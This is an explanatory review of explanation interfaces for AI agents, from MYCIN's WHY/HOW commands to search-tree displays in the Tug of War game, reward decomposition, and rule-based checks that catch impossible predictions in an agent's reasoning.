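# Explanation interfaces for AI systems and how to match explanations to their recipients

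## Background: explanations, interfaces and the people who read them

An explanation interface is the display and controls a person uses to see and question an AI system's reasons for its actions or answers. Engineers have built such interfaces since the 1970s, first for programs that advised doctors, later for game-playing agents (an agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal), and now for language-model agents that browse the web and write code.

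*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) describes the sort of person who needs an explanation, a test pilot called "Pat" who must work out when a human should override the decisions of a new AI-powered aircraft. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system made 1,000 decisions on its test flights and got 970 of them right. If 24 of the 30 errors fell among the 40 decisions made in heavy crosswinds, the system was wrong 60 percent of the time in those winds and less than 1 percent of the time otherwise. Knowing that the system is 97 percent accurate overall is then little help to Pat when facing a crosswind landing. Pat also has no answer key, because only Pat knows how this aircraft has been behaving and more than one response might turn out well. Seeing the reasoning behind the decision at hand could help.

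### Recipients, mental models and reliance

Pat is the explanation's intended recipient, who has a role, some knowledge and a decision to make. Dodge (2022), in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, mentions auditors, developers and end users as people who need different tools. Pat is also a non-specialist, meaning a person without AI training who may still know the domain thoroughly. Khanna and colleagues recruited such people for their experiment, selecting those with at least ten hours of strategy gaming experience and excluding anyone who had ever taken a class in AI or machine learning.

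An explanation is useful only if it improves the recipient's mental model, the picture of how the system works that they use to predict what it will do. Researchers cannot observe this model, so they have to infer it from what people write or predict. In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) used both methods with 124 people who watched an agent play a simple game. The participants predicted the agent's choice at 14 points and, at the end, described how they thought it decided. Those who had seen two kinds of explanation together wrote significantly better descriptions than those who had seen none. But predictions in every group varied widely from one decision to the next, with no sign of improvement, so people can apparently describe a system better and still predict it poorly.

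A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, because a fluent and persuasive explanation can omit or misstate the computation that mattered. A faithful explanation can still be incomplete. For example, an interface might show five of the twenty options an agent considered, each with its true score, but omit the option that would have exposed a mistake.

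Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) emphasizes the person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference, so somebody who accepts everything from a system that happens to be right does not meet the standard. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a finer scheme that starts from the person's own answer. A doctor who drops a correct diagnosis for the system's wrong one has over-relied, and one who keeps it has rightly relied on their own judgement. If the doctor starts out wrong and the system is right, switching is correct and failing to switch is an error. The scheme can't classify cases where doctor and system agree from the start, since nobody can tell whether the advice made any difference. It also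 fits badly when the person has no answer of their own, which is usually the case when somebody sends an agent to buy tickets.

### Failures, faults and the scope of an explanation

Khanna and colleagues adapt two terms from software engineering to distinguish a bad decision from the bad reasoning behind it. A failure is a visible decision that falls short of the observer's standard. A fault, or bug, is the erroneous reasoning that may produce a failure.

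Faulty reasoning and unsatisfactory behavior can each occur without the other. An agent may reason badly and still choose well by luck, and Pat would want to know about it because the agent may not be lucky on the next flight. A landing can also fall short of a cautious pilot's standard even though the reasoning contains no mistake, because the builders told the system to value speed. Two pilots could disagree about whether that landing was a failure. Some faults are much harder to dispute. Khanna and colleagues found that their game-playing agent predicted that the health of a player's base would rise over time, which the rules of the game do not allow. Repairing a fault may require much more than finding it.

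Explanations also differ in how much they try to cover. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, makes the usual distinction between local explanations, which account for one choice of action, and global ones, which account for the agent's behaviour as a whole. Some methods fall in between and explain a particular run of play. The distinction matters for Pat, whose immediate question is local (should I override this?) but who will eventually have to set a general rule for when to override. Dodge and colleagues wanted their participants to answer a general question, in what circumstances they would want the agent to play on their behalf, but gave them explanations of one decision at a time. People in that position have to generalise from the few decisions they have looked at, which can easily leave out conditions such as the crosswind.

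### How an agent chooses an action

The information an interface can show depends on how the agent makes its choices. Most of the game agents in this research were trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Saulières defines the standard terms. A state is the information that describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of the pieces on a board. An action is a choice open to the agent in that state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A value estimate predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given state onwards; in a game, this may be the chance of winning.

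Some agents also have a model of their surroundings, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. This lets them search ahead. Khanna and colleagues' agent, which plays a strategy game called Tug of War, searches roughly as follows. It lists the available actions, scores them quickly and discards the weak ones, then does the same for the opponent's possible replies. The model predicts the state that would result from each remaining pair of action and reply. The agent repeats the procedure from those predicted states, stops after a fixed number of steps, estimates the value of each state it has reached, and passes those values back through the search to choose its current action.

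The agent carries the estimated values back up the tree using a rule called minimax, which assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the agent. Suppose the agent has two actions and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to action A lead to states where the agent has a 90 percent and a 30 percent chance of winning, and the replies to action B lead to states with 60 and 50 percent. Minimax rates A at 30 percent and B at 50, so the agent plays B, even though A has the best single outcome. An observer can question every part of this tree. For example, the model may have predicted a state that the rules forbid, or the position rated at 30 percent may be one that any decent player would call won.

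A model-free agent has no such tree and maps the situation straight to an action. For example, a trained network might take in the state and score each action, and the agent then takes the one with the highest score. An interface can display those scores side by side but has no predicted outcomes to show beneath them, so the display can grow wider but not deeper, as Dodge describes it.

Dodge and colleagues gave 11 people searching explanations and another 11 shallow ones, on otherwise identical interfaces. The first group made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the second group. They also reported flaws or confusion 9 times, compared with 4. The groups were small, and the researchers counted remarks without checking their accuracy, so the results are better evidence that people engaged with the deeper explanations than that they understood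 the agent.

### From expert systems to language-model agents

The oldest explanation interfaces were part of expert systems, programs that reasoned with if-then rules obtained from human experts. The best documented is MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command that printed the rule in use as LISP code, and how the team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

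*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session with MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, lists what it has already established about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen, and prints the rule that connects these facts to the question. If the physician types WHY again, the program moves up one level in its reasoning and explains why it needs the category. Typing HOW moves down through the reasoning instead. For example, when the physician asks how the program knew the result of the stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

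These explanations came from the rules and the record of the consultation that had led to the question, which made them faithful in a way that has been hard to match in later systems. But when Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he found that the program could recite the rules but not justify them. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The system didn't include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. An experienced physician might remember this, but a student could not. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) described a prototype that used information about what was complex and what was important to generate explanations suited to the user, so the idea of tailoring is about as old as the field.

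Machine learning then replaced readable rules with networks that nobody could print out in English. In response, DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017. According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the programme paired more explainable models with explanation interfaces and required tests on people that measured satisfaction, mental models, task performance and appropriate trust. Eleven teams built systems. The Oregon State University team worked on strategy games, and its project produced the experiments by Khanna, Dodge and their colleagues.

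Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. They preferred systems that explained themselves, though preference alone is weak evidence that they made better decisions. Turek also reports that explanations improved performance only when tasks were hard enough for people to need them, and that they helped more when the system was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also lower performance.

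Today's language-model agents show their users a trace, a record of plans, steps, screenshots and reasons. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that coding agents mix commands and their results with a running commentary in ordinary language. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying museum tickets. The user can edit the plan so that the agent prefers the museum's own website, take over the browser, and approve the payment. But if the agent has picked the wrong day, these controls don't help until the user notices.

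The trace also raises the problem of faithfulness in a form that MYCIN's users did not face. A search tree contains the computation that chose the action, but a language model's stated reasons are more text from the model and may not match what drove the choice. Researchers cannot observe the decision process, so they test faithfulness with indirect measures, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that the results can vary with the task and the model.

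### Reading the statistics

Experiments on finding faults usually report recall and precision. Recall is the share of the real faults that a person reports, and precision is the share of that person's reports that are real faults. If a system has 10 faults and a reviewer files 8 reports, 2 of which identify different real faults, recall is 2 out of 10 (20 percent) and precision is 2 out of 8 (25 percent). Judging a reviewer requires both figures. A reviewer who filed 50 reports and found 8 of the 10 faults would have 80 percent recall but 16 percent precision, and whoever fixed the system would have to sort through 42 false reports.

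Cohen's d, a measure of effect size, expresses the difference between two groups' averages in units of their pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their own group's average. In the experiment of Khanna and colleagues, people who worked through a structured review called After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) had an average recall, or share of faults found, of 0.233, against 0.080 for people who saw the same explanations without it. Dividing the difference of 0.153 by the pooled standard deviation of about 0.136 gives a d of roughly 1.1. Khanna and colleagues treat values under 0.2 as no effect, 0.2 to 0.5 as small, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.8 or more as large. The effect is therefore large, but d doesn't measure how well either group did, and the better group still missed more than three quarters of the faults.

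Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples, which otherwise exaggerate differences slightly. With 12 people split into two equal groups, the correction shrinks the figure by about 8 percent. The sign shows the direction of the difference. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report a g of −0.65 for the time people took to find errors with a new interface, meaning they were faster with it. That study had 12 participants, and the correction does not reduce the wide margin of uncertainty that comes with such a small sample.

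## Showing the actions an agent considered and the outcomes it predicted

The agent that Khanna and colleagues gave to non-specialists has a screen that shows parts of its search tree. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) describes the agent and a version of that screen in detail. (RL is reinforcement learning, and a planning-based agent searches ahead before it acts.) Lam, Lin and colleagues, who wrote the paper, had found no earlier work that studied search trees as explanations in a principled way. Users need some knowledge of the game to read the display.

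### The game

The Oregon State team built Tug of War on the engine of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The map has a top and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at their end of each lane. Before each 30-second wave, the players buy buildings, which each produce one soldier per wave. The soldiers walk down their lane and attack whatever they meet, and the players can't steer them. Whoever destroys an enemy base wins. If all four bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

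In the game described in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), a building for marines costs 50 minerals, one for banelings 75 and one for immortals 200. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings and banelings beat marines. Each player receives 100 minerals per wave, plus 75 for each pylon they own, up to three. Players can build in only one lane at a time, and neither sees the other's purchase until both have committed.

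The number of possible purchases grows quickly as a player saves minerals. Leaving pylons aside, a player with 100 minerals has 7 options, including buying nothing, while a player with 1,000 minerals has 715.

### Three learned parts and a search

The agent works from a summary of the game that a person can also read. The summary uses roughly 70 numbers to describe the wave number, the health of the four bases, the agent's unspent money, both players' buildings and pylons, and how many soldiers of each type are in each quarter of each lane. It omits the health of individual soldiers, so explanations drawn from it can't include that information.

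Three learned parts use this summary. An action ranker quickly scores each possible purchase. A transition model takes a state and both players' purchases and predicts the state 30 seconds later. A state-value function estimates the chance of winning from a given state. The ranker and the value function use the same neural network, which the team trained for two days by having the agent play against earlier versions of itself. The transition model is a separate network trained on recorded games. It predicts a single next state, even though the fighting is partly random.

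AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, searches a similar tree but works out each next position from the exact rules, so every position in the tree is legal. The Tug of War agent has to predict its next states, so its tree can contain states that could never occur.

The search goes two waves deep, or one minute of play. At the first level, the ranker keeps 20 of the agent's possible purchases and 10 of the opponent's, and the transition model predicts the result of every pairing, which makes 200 states. For each of those states, the ranker keeps 5 purchases for the agent and 3 for the opponent, which makes 3,000 end states. The value function scores the end states, and minimax uses those scores to evaluate the 20 purchases the agent is choosing between. Without the ranker, two players with 1,000 minerals each would have 511,225 pairings at the first level alone.

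### A small tree worked by hand

Suppose the agent is choosing between marines in the top lane and an immortal in the bottom lane. The opponent has two replies to each, and both sides have two options again in the next wave, which gives 16 end states. The table shows made-up chances of winning, in percent.

| Agent's purchase | Opponent's reply | End states after follow-up 1 | End states after follow-up 2 | Value of the predicted state |
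|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines, top | Banelings | 70 or 55 | 80 or 40 | 55 |
| Marines, top | Marines | 75 or 65 | 60 or 50 | 65 |
| Immortal, bottom | Banelings | 90 or 85 | 70 or 60 | 85 |
| Immortal, bottom | Marines | 45 or 35 | 65 or 48 | 48 |

The calculation starts from the end states. Each follow-up is worth the lower figure in its pair, so in the first row follow-up 1 is worth 55 and follow-up 2 is worth 40. The agent would choose follow-up 1, which makes the predicted state in that row worth 55. The opponent also chooses between the first two rows and would take the lower value, which makes marines worth 55. An immortal is worth 48 by the same steps, so the agent buys marines. The line of play that produced the 55, called the principal variation, is what the search predicts if both sides choose as minimax assumes.

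Now suppose the agent had scored the end state worth 48 at 62, because its transition model predicted a healthier base than the rules allow. Follow-up 2 in the last row and buying an immortal would then both be worth 62, so the agent would buy the immortal instead. An error in one of the 16 scores would have changed the decision. But if the 80 in the first row were 99, the decision would stay the same, because the opponent would still choose the 40. Someone who finds an error therefore has to trace it up the tree to learn whether it affected the decision.

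Minimax also fits the game imperfectly. It assumes the opponent sees each purchase before replying, but in Tug of War purchases stay secret until both sides have committed. The search therefore underrates purchases that work by surprise. It also never randomizes its choice, although doing so can be the best policy when each type of soldier beats one type and loses to another.

### What the screen shows

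The user starts with a replay of a finished game and a timeline of numbered decision points. Selecting a point shows a graph of the agent's estimated chance of winning for each of the 20 purchases, sorted from best to worst. A flat graph means the agent estimated that the choice hardly mattered, so the user can look for steep drops to find decisions worth examining.

A button then opens the tree, which runs from left to right. The current state is on the far left, drawn as a small map of bases, buildings and soldiers. A house-shaped box follows, showing both players' purchases, with a line separating the top lane from the bottom lane. The predicted state is next, and each base in it has a health bar, with green for remaining health and red for the damage the agent predicts. A second box and a second predicted state complete the sequence.

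The interface also splits the chance of winning by how the game would end, such as the agent destroying the enemy's top base. These probabilities add up to 1 across both players, and the agent's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of its own ways of winning.

Lam and colleagues reproduce the tree for the twentieth decision of one game. The agent's top-rated purchase was one marine building and one immortal building in the top lane, and it predicted that the opponent would add five marine buildings there. Looking two waves ahead, it estimated an 88.8 percent chance of winning by destroying the enemy's top base. Marines beat immortals, but immortals also do heavy damage to bases, so the purchase may make sense as a race to destroy the base first. The user can check this against the predicted health bars. The user can also open the agent's fourth-best purchase, which it rated at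 84.0 percent.

At first the screen shows only the principal variation. The user can add the next-best purchase at any point, follow it to full depth, and place lines side by side to compare them. The version that Dodge and colleagues tested began with the five best purchases, each with the opponent's most effective reply. Ten of the 21 people whose screens they analysed only panned and zoomed, so they saw nothing beyond the opening view.

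### A faithful record that nobody can read whole

Lam and colleagues call the tree a "sound certificate" of the decision. Anyone who repeats the minimax calculation on the 3,000 end values will get the same purchase the agent made, because the agent used that calculation to choose it.

The end values come from a neural network, without any explanation. Dodge and colleagues compare them to axioms, and the values higher up to theorems that hold if the axioms do. One of their participants asked, "Where does the % come from?", which the tree doesn't show. The tree also leaves out the purchases that the ranker discarded. When the agent has 1,000 minerals to spend, the tree includes predicted outcomes for 20 of more than 700 possible purchases. Some participants wanted to know why the agent had left money unspent, but that question is about a whole class of purchases, and the agent doesn't group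 them that way.

Reading all 3,200 predicted states for one decision would also take almost nine hours at ten seconds per state, and a game can have as many as 40 decisions.

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody has to read the whole search tree. If the planning method is sound, mistakes must come from the learned parts, so a person can check single predictions and ignore how the search combines them. For example, they can judge whether a predicted state could follow from the current state and two given purchases. Assuming sound planning is a little too strong for this agent, because purchases are secret. The 2021 team also found a search that had continued past a lost position, which they thought might be an error in how the agent builds its trees. Still, the approach breaks an unreadable tree into thousands of small questions that a player could answer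 one at a time.

A computer can answer some of those questions for every tree at once. The 2022 team stored the trees in a database and let AI researchers write rules, for example that a base's health must never rise from one state to the next. The database returned every prediction that broke the rule. Other rules checked that swapping the top and bottom lanes left the estimated chance of winning unchanged. Somebody still has to think of each rule, and looking through a few trees is a good way to get ideas.

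### Splitting the value by type of reward

Most research on explaining reinforcement learning concerns agents that don't search, and the most common methods for explaining a single action point to parts of the input. Saulières counts 54 works that use such methods and about 30 that explain an action by its expected outcome. A heat map over the game screen can show that the enemy's base influenced the choice, but not what the agent predicted would happen to that base.

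One way to get at outcomes without a tree is to split the value estimate into parts. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the fact that many rewards are sums. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the reward combines a crash penalty, a landing bonus, fuel costs and shaping rewards, which are extra points for things like low speed that help the agent learn. An ordinary agent learns one value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Theirs learns a value for each type of reward, and these add up to the total:

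Q(s, a) = Q_crash(s, a) + Q_landing(s, a) + Q_fuel(s, a) + …

To compare two actions, the interface subtracts one set of values from the other and draws a bar for each type. If there are too many bars, it can reduce them to a "minimal sufficient explanation". Suppose that firing the main engine beats doing nothing by 30 points on speed, 15 on distance to the landing pad and 5 on angle, but loses by 25 on main-engine fuel, 6 on side-engine fuel and 1 on leg contact. The disadvantages total 32, and the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is speed and distance, which total 45. The interface then adds just enough disadvantages to show that both advantages are necessary. Without distance, the advantages would total only 30, so the interface shows the two fuel disadvantages, which total 31, and leaves out angle and leg contact.

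Using these bars, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that their trained agent chose actions almost entirely based on shaping rewards. Even close to the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, its choices depended on speed and distance. The designers would want to know that, because their actual goal is a safe landing. But the bars don't show future states, so a person can see that an action carries a higher crash penalty without knowing where or when the crash would happen. Saulières describes a 2024 method by Towers and colleagues that predicts each of the next several rewards, which would at least help with the timing.

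The split can also mislead if the agent learns the parts separately. An older algorithm called HRA estimates each part as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues ran it in a small grid world where treasure is worth 15 points and ends the game, and gold is worth 10. In the cell just below the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall. HRA valued that move at about 25 points because it added the treasure the agent could still get by pursuing only treasure to the gold it could still get by pursuing only gold. It valued stepping up to the treasure at 15. The remedy is to estimate every part under the policy the agent actually follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the parts then converge to their correct values when the agent stores its estimates in a table. They did not prove this for neural networks, although the networks they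 trained this way in the grid world came very close to the true values.

The Tug of War agent learned its values with the same technique, so its screen can break down the chance of winning by type of ending. The screen also shows the user the predicted state.

### Intended outcomes recorded during training

A value estimate summarises the future an agent expects without recording what happens in it. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) show this in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* with an example in which an agent can start by going up or down and can collect 2 points by either route. Both actions have a value of 2, so the values don't identify the route the agent will take. They conclude that no method can reliably recover the expected future from a trained agent's values.

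One solution is to record the outcomes an agent expects as it learns. Alongside the value of each action, the agent keeps a belief map of how many times it expects to visit each state after taking that action. Each time the agent updates the value, it makes a matching update to the map, so the value always equals the sum of each state's expected visits multiplied by its reward. In blackjack, with 1 point for a win and minus 1 for a loss, the map for drawing a card might give a 50 percent chance of winning, 10 percent of tying and 40 percent of losing, which makes the value 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. A 55 percent chance of winning and 45 percent of losing would give the same value, so only the map distinguishes the two predictions.

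Yau and colleagues used the maps to diagnose why a blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed set of experience stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21. In a taxi simulation, they subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best. In one case, the difference showed that the two actions led to different but equally good routes. In another, it showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was.

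A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show their order. It is guaranteed to match the values for agents that keep their estimates in a table and start them at zero, but for deep networks it is an approximation. Yau and colleagues also say that the method suits small problems that are easy to draw. Tug of War, with its dozens of soldiers, has far too many states for that.

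### Why this and not that

People often ask for an explanation because they expected something else. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets users name the action they expected. The system simulates the paths that would follow from the agent's choice and the user's, then compares them using influence predictors, which are extra networks trained alongside the agent, one for each source of reward. If a robot went down around a wall when the user expected it to go up, the explanation might be "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs."

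This is easier to act on than two values, since the user could block off the stairs. But the sentence overstates what the networks compute. Each influence predictor learns how strongly its source of reward influences a state, assuming that the agent heads for that source from then on. The same assumption made HRA walk into the wall, but it does less harm here because the predictors don't control the robot. A high reading for the stairs means that they are within easy reach, but it doesn't estimate the chance of falling.

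*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents an interface, PolicyExplainer, that answers such questions with the conditions under which an agent chooses an action instead of the action's consequences. It fits a decision tree to the agent's choices and displays the features that separate one action from another, such as the number of infected cells at which an agent recommends a different HIV drug. It also shows when the agent takes a given action, which a display of one decision cannot do. However, the explanation is only as faithful to the agent's policy as the fitted tree is, and the user has to understand the features.

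Other researchers also explain the agent's choice of action, but they change the situation, generating a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. Saulières found only five works that do this. In one image generated for the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the Ms. Pac-Man character was missing, so a user could learn little from it. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far tried such methods only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

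The simplest way to contrast actions is to compare their chances of success. Saulières describes a method by Cruz and colleagues that records during training how often the agent reached its goal from each state and in how many steps. The agent can then report, for example, that turning left succeeds 85 percent of the time and turning right 60 percent. These figures are easy to understand, but Pat, the test pilot, could not learn from them whether the other 15 percent are bumpy landings or crashes.

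### Whose prediction is on the screen

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that explains the behaviour of simulated vehicles. When someone asks why a car changed lanes, a language model sends commands to a driving simulator. It might rerun the scene without another vehicle, or with the car made to stay in its lane. In the paper's example, the car stays in its lane when the vehicle that had merged in front of it is removed, and the final explanation names that vehicle as the cause.

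AXIS was tested with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Ratings of the explanations' correctness rose by at least 7.7 percent over the baselines with every model, and accuracy at predicting a vehicle's goal from the explanation rose by 23 percent with four of them. Accuracy at predicting its next action stayed about the same. Another language model did the rating and predicting, so these results don't show whether people would understand more.

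AXIS needs no access to the inside of the agent, which is an advantage when there is no tree to inspect. It does need a simulator that reproduces both the surroundings and how the vehicles make decisions. The outcomes it reports come from that simulator, whereas the Tug of War screen displays the agent's own predictions, including its mistakes. If the agent's model wrongly predicts that a base will regain health, an accurate simulator would show the base losing health, and the user wouldn't see the mistake. Simulated outcomes are good evidence about what caused an action or what it would lead to, but they can't replace the agent's own predictions for finding faults in its reasoning.

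### Internal states with no human meaning

All of this depends on states that a person can read, but some agents search over states that they have learned to represent. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, predicts a future position as a list of numbers that helps it choose well but doesn't correspond to pieces or squares. Its search tree is as faithful a record as the one in Tug of War, and an interface could still display the moves and the estimated chances of winning. But the interface couldn't draw the predicted position, as the Tug of War screen does with its small map, and nobody could check whether that position was possible. Replaying the moves under the real rules would produce a legal position, though not the one the agent had predicted.

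Lam and colleagues therefore limited their rule-checking method to agents with readable states, and wrote in 2022 that no method could reliably translate learned states. The problem grows as agents work from camera images and other raw data that no designer has summarized for them. Yau and colleagues suggest training detectors for concepts that people already use, such as a pinned piece in chess, and recording expected outcomes in those terms. A user could then learn that a move is expected to lead to a pinned knight, but would learn nothing about concepts that have no detector.

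## Common-sense violations and why a non-specialist can see them

A common-sense violation is a step in an agent's reasoning that contradicts a rule that the observer knows holds in every case. The observer has to be able to point to the step, such as a predicted state or an estimated chance of winning. In Tug of War, "bases never regain health" is such a rule. "Marines beat immortals" is only a tendency, because the outcome also depends on how many of each unit there are.

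The term "common-sense violations" is slightly loose. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes Lenat and colleagues, who define common sense as the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have, for example that an object can't be in two places at once. The rules for bases in Tug of War don't fit that definition, but anyone who has had the game explained to them knows these rules and can apply them without knowing anything about neural networks.

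An observer can also spot a violation without knowing the correct answer. To judge whether a move was the best available, an observer has to know how the alternatives would have turned out. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, a 2023 paper on planning agents, points out that this is as hard as solving the planning problem itself. Checking a rule can be much easier. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates this with a program that computes factorials. Someone who doesn't know the value of 11! can still tell that the program is wrong if its answer isn't 11 times its answer for 10!.

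### Bad moves, odd moves and expert errors

An agent can make a bad decision without committing a violation. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues follow an invented user, Jane, through a game that the Tug of War agent lost. The agent predicted that its opponent would buy a single immortal in the bottom lane, but the opponent bought nine marines there. At its next decision the agent bought in the top lane, and it later lost in the bottom lane. The prediction was wrong and the purchase was probably a mistake, but neither was a violation that Jane could flag, because the opponent could have bought one immortal and the rules allow a purchase in either lane.

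The same purchase shows why a surprising move is hard to judge. Jane first guesses that the agent was racing to win in the top lane before it lost in the bottom lane. If it had succeeded, the purchase would have looked inspired.

People may also object to a move because their goal differs from the one the agent was built to pursue. The Tug of War agent earns one point for a win and nothing for a loss, regardless of the margin. A player who likes to keep a safe margin might dislike many of its purchases without finding any false predictions.

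Some errors are invisible to anyone without training in the subject. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions that language models had written to hard physics questions. Twenty-four had the right final answer but at least one false step. Non-specialists don't know the rules they would need to check such steps, and even experts struggled to locate them. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on exactly where the first one was.

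### Five violations in 13 lost games

In 2021 Lam and colleagues had five people search the agent's trees for flaws. Three were main developers of the software and two were primary designers of the agent and its training. They worked together for about four hours, over several sessions, on 13 games the agent had lost, because bad reasoning had presumably contributed to those losses. They learned little from early decisions, because a strong agent can recover from almost any opening purchase. They had more success with decisions just before a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning, and with those where the estimate varied sharply from one purchase to the next.

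| What the agent predicted | Rule it breaks | What the user has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly destroyed base has more health one wave later | Damage to a base is permanent | Two successive states |
| The opponent has two immortals but no building that produces them | Each type of soldier needs its own building | Soldiers and buildings in one state |
| The bottom lane holds different numbers of marines in two futures, though both players bought only in the top lane | The lanes do not affect each other | Two branches of the tree |
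| The agent's base has about zero health, but play continues and the agent may still win | The game ends when a base falls | A state and what follows it |
| Two almost identical lines of play lead to similar states, but one predicts the fall of the enemy's top base and the other the fall of the bottom base | Similar positions should have similar outcomes | Two branches of the tree |

The healing base and the immortals are the clearest cases, because no legal sequence of play could produce them. The group suspected that the agent had seen too few examples of either situation. It usually won, so late in training it rarely saw its own bases close to destruction, and it rarely used immortals in that lane.

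In the lane violation, the agent's model predicted different numbers of surviving soldiers in the bottom lane for two futures, even though the lane's situation was the same in both. The model gives a single answer for each situation, so the predictions should have matched. Real battles in the game are partly random, and the same soldiers could leave different numbers alive, so a player who knew the game but didn't know that the model gives only one answer might reasonably let the difference pass.

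In the continued game, the agent gave a losing future some chance of success and passed that value up the tree, where it ranked above an arguably better alternative. The observer has to decide how close to zero a base's predicted health must be to count as destroyed, because a base with two health points left is still standing.

The near-identical actions break no written rule. Tabatabai and colleagues describe a starker case, in which the agent estimated its chance of winning at 98.7 percent with one purchase and 0.5 percent with another that had one fewer marine. The marine is the weakest soldier in the game, so Jane reports the pair as a fault. She is probably right, but one soldier can occasionally decide a close battle. Such a finding is a good reason to investigate, whereas a healing base proves that a prediction is wrong.

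All five people had helped build the system, so the study doesn't show that non-specialists could do the same. Lam and colleagues chose experts as the likely first users of such a tool. They also looked only at defeats, so we don't know how often the same violations occur in games the agent wins. There is some evidence that people can describe such violations without technical vocabulary. In the later experiment by Khanna and colleagues, a participant with no AI training wrote of an enemy base's health bar, "It's low in the first state and then becomes full."

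### From one sighting to a test suite

The group could describe most of the violations in one sentence each, and a sentence such as "health never rises" is easy to turn into code. It wrote a script that searched every state in every tree from six lost games. In four of the six, the agent had predicted a rise in base health at the decision just before it lost. Some of the predicted gains exceeded 10 percent, enough to mislead the agent in a close game.

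The impossible predictions may not have caused the defeats. A base is usually close to destruction just before a defeat, and the group believed that the model was weakest when health was low, so the violation would tend to appear then whether or not it did any harm. Running the script on games that the agent nearly lost and then won would help to show whether the predictions contributed to the defeats.

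In 2022, Lam and colleagues turned the single script into a general method by building a database of search trees. They borrowed the idea from CheckList, which tests language software with templates. For example, adding "not" to a cheerful sentence should change how the software classifies its mood. Their version can check transitions (such as rising health), symmetries (such as swapped lanes) and single states (such as one with soldiers that no building could have produced).

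They tried it on one lost game by an agent that won 80 to 90 percent of its games against opponents that don't search ahead. The agent predicted 103,520 transitions during the game, and in 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the enemy's top base gained health. Another rule found 6,311 cases where a base took damage even though the other player owned no buildings and so had no soldiers to cause it. Immortals appeared without a building to produce them in 663 predicted states, 611 of them at the last decision before the defeat. Banelings appeared without one in only two. The agent bought banelings more often than immortals, which fits the developers' suspicion that it makes these errors where it lacks experience.

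Seven graduate students then wrote rules of their own in a two-hour session that began with a half-hour tutorial. They had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed strictly from the game, 12 described what usually happens, and 16 were wrong. Among the 110 usable rules, 61 concerned cause and effect, such as soldiers without a building. Another 22 concerned symmetry, 20 concerned values outside their possible range, and 7 concerned quantities that can only increase or only decrease. About two thirds of the usable rules were not adapted from the examples the students were given. People can evidently learn enough about a game in half an hour to write good tests for it, though these students already knew how such agents work.

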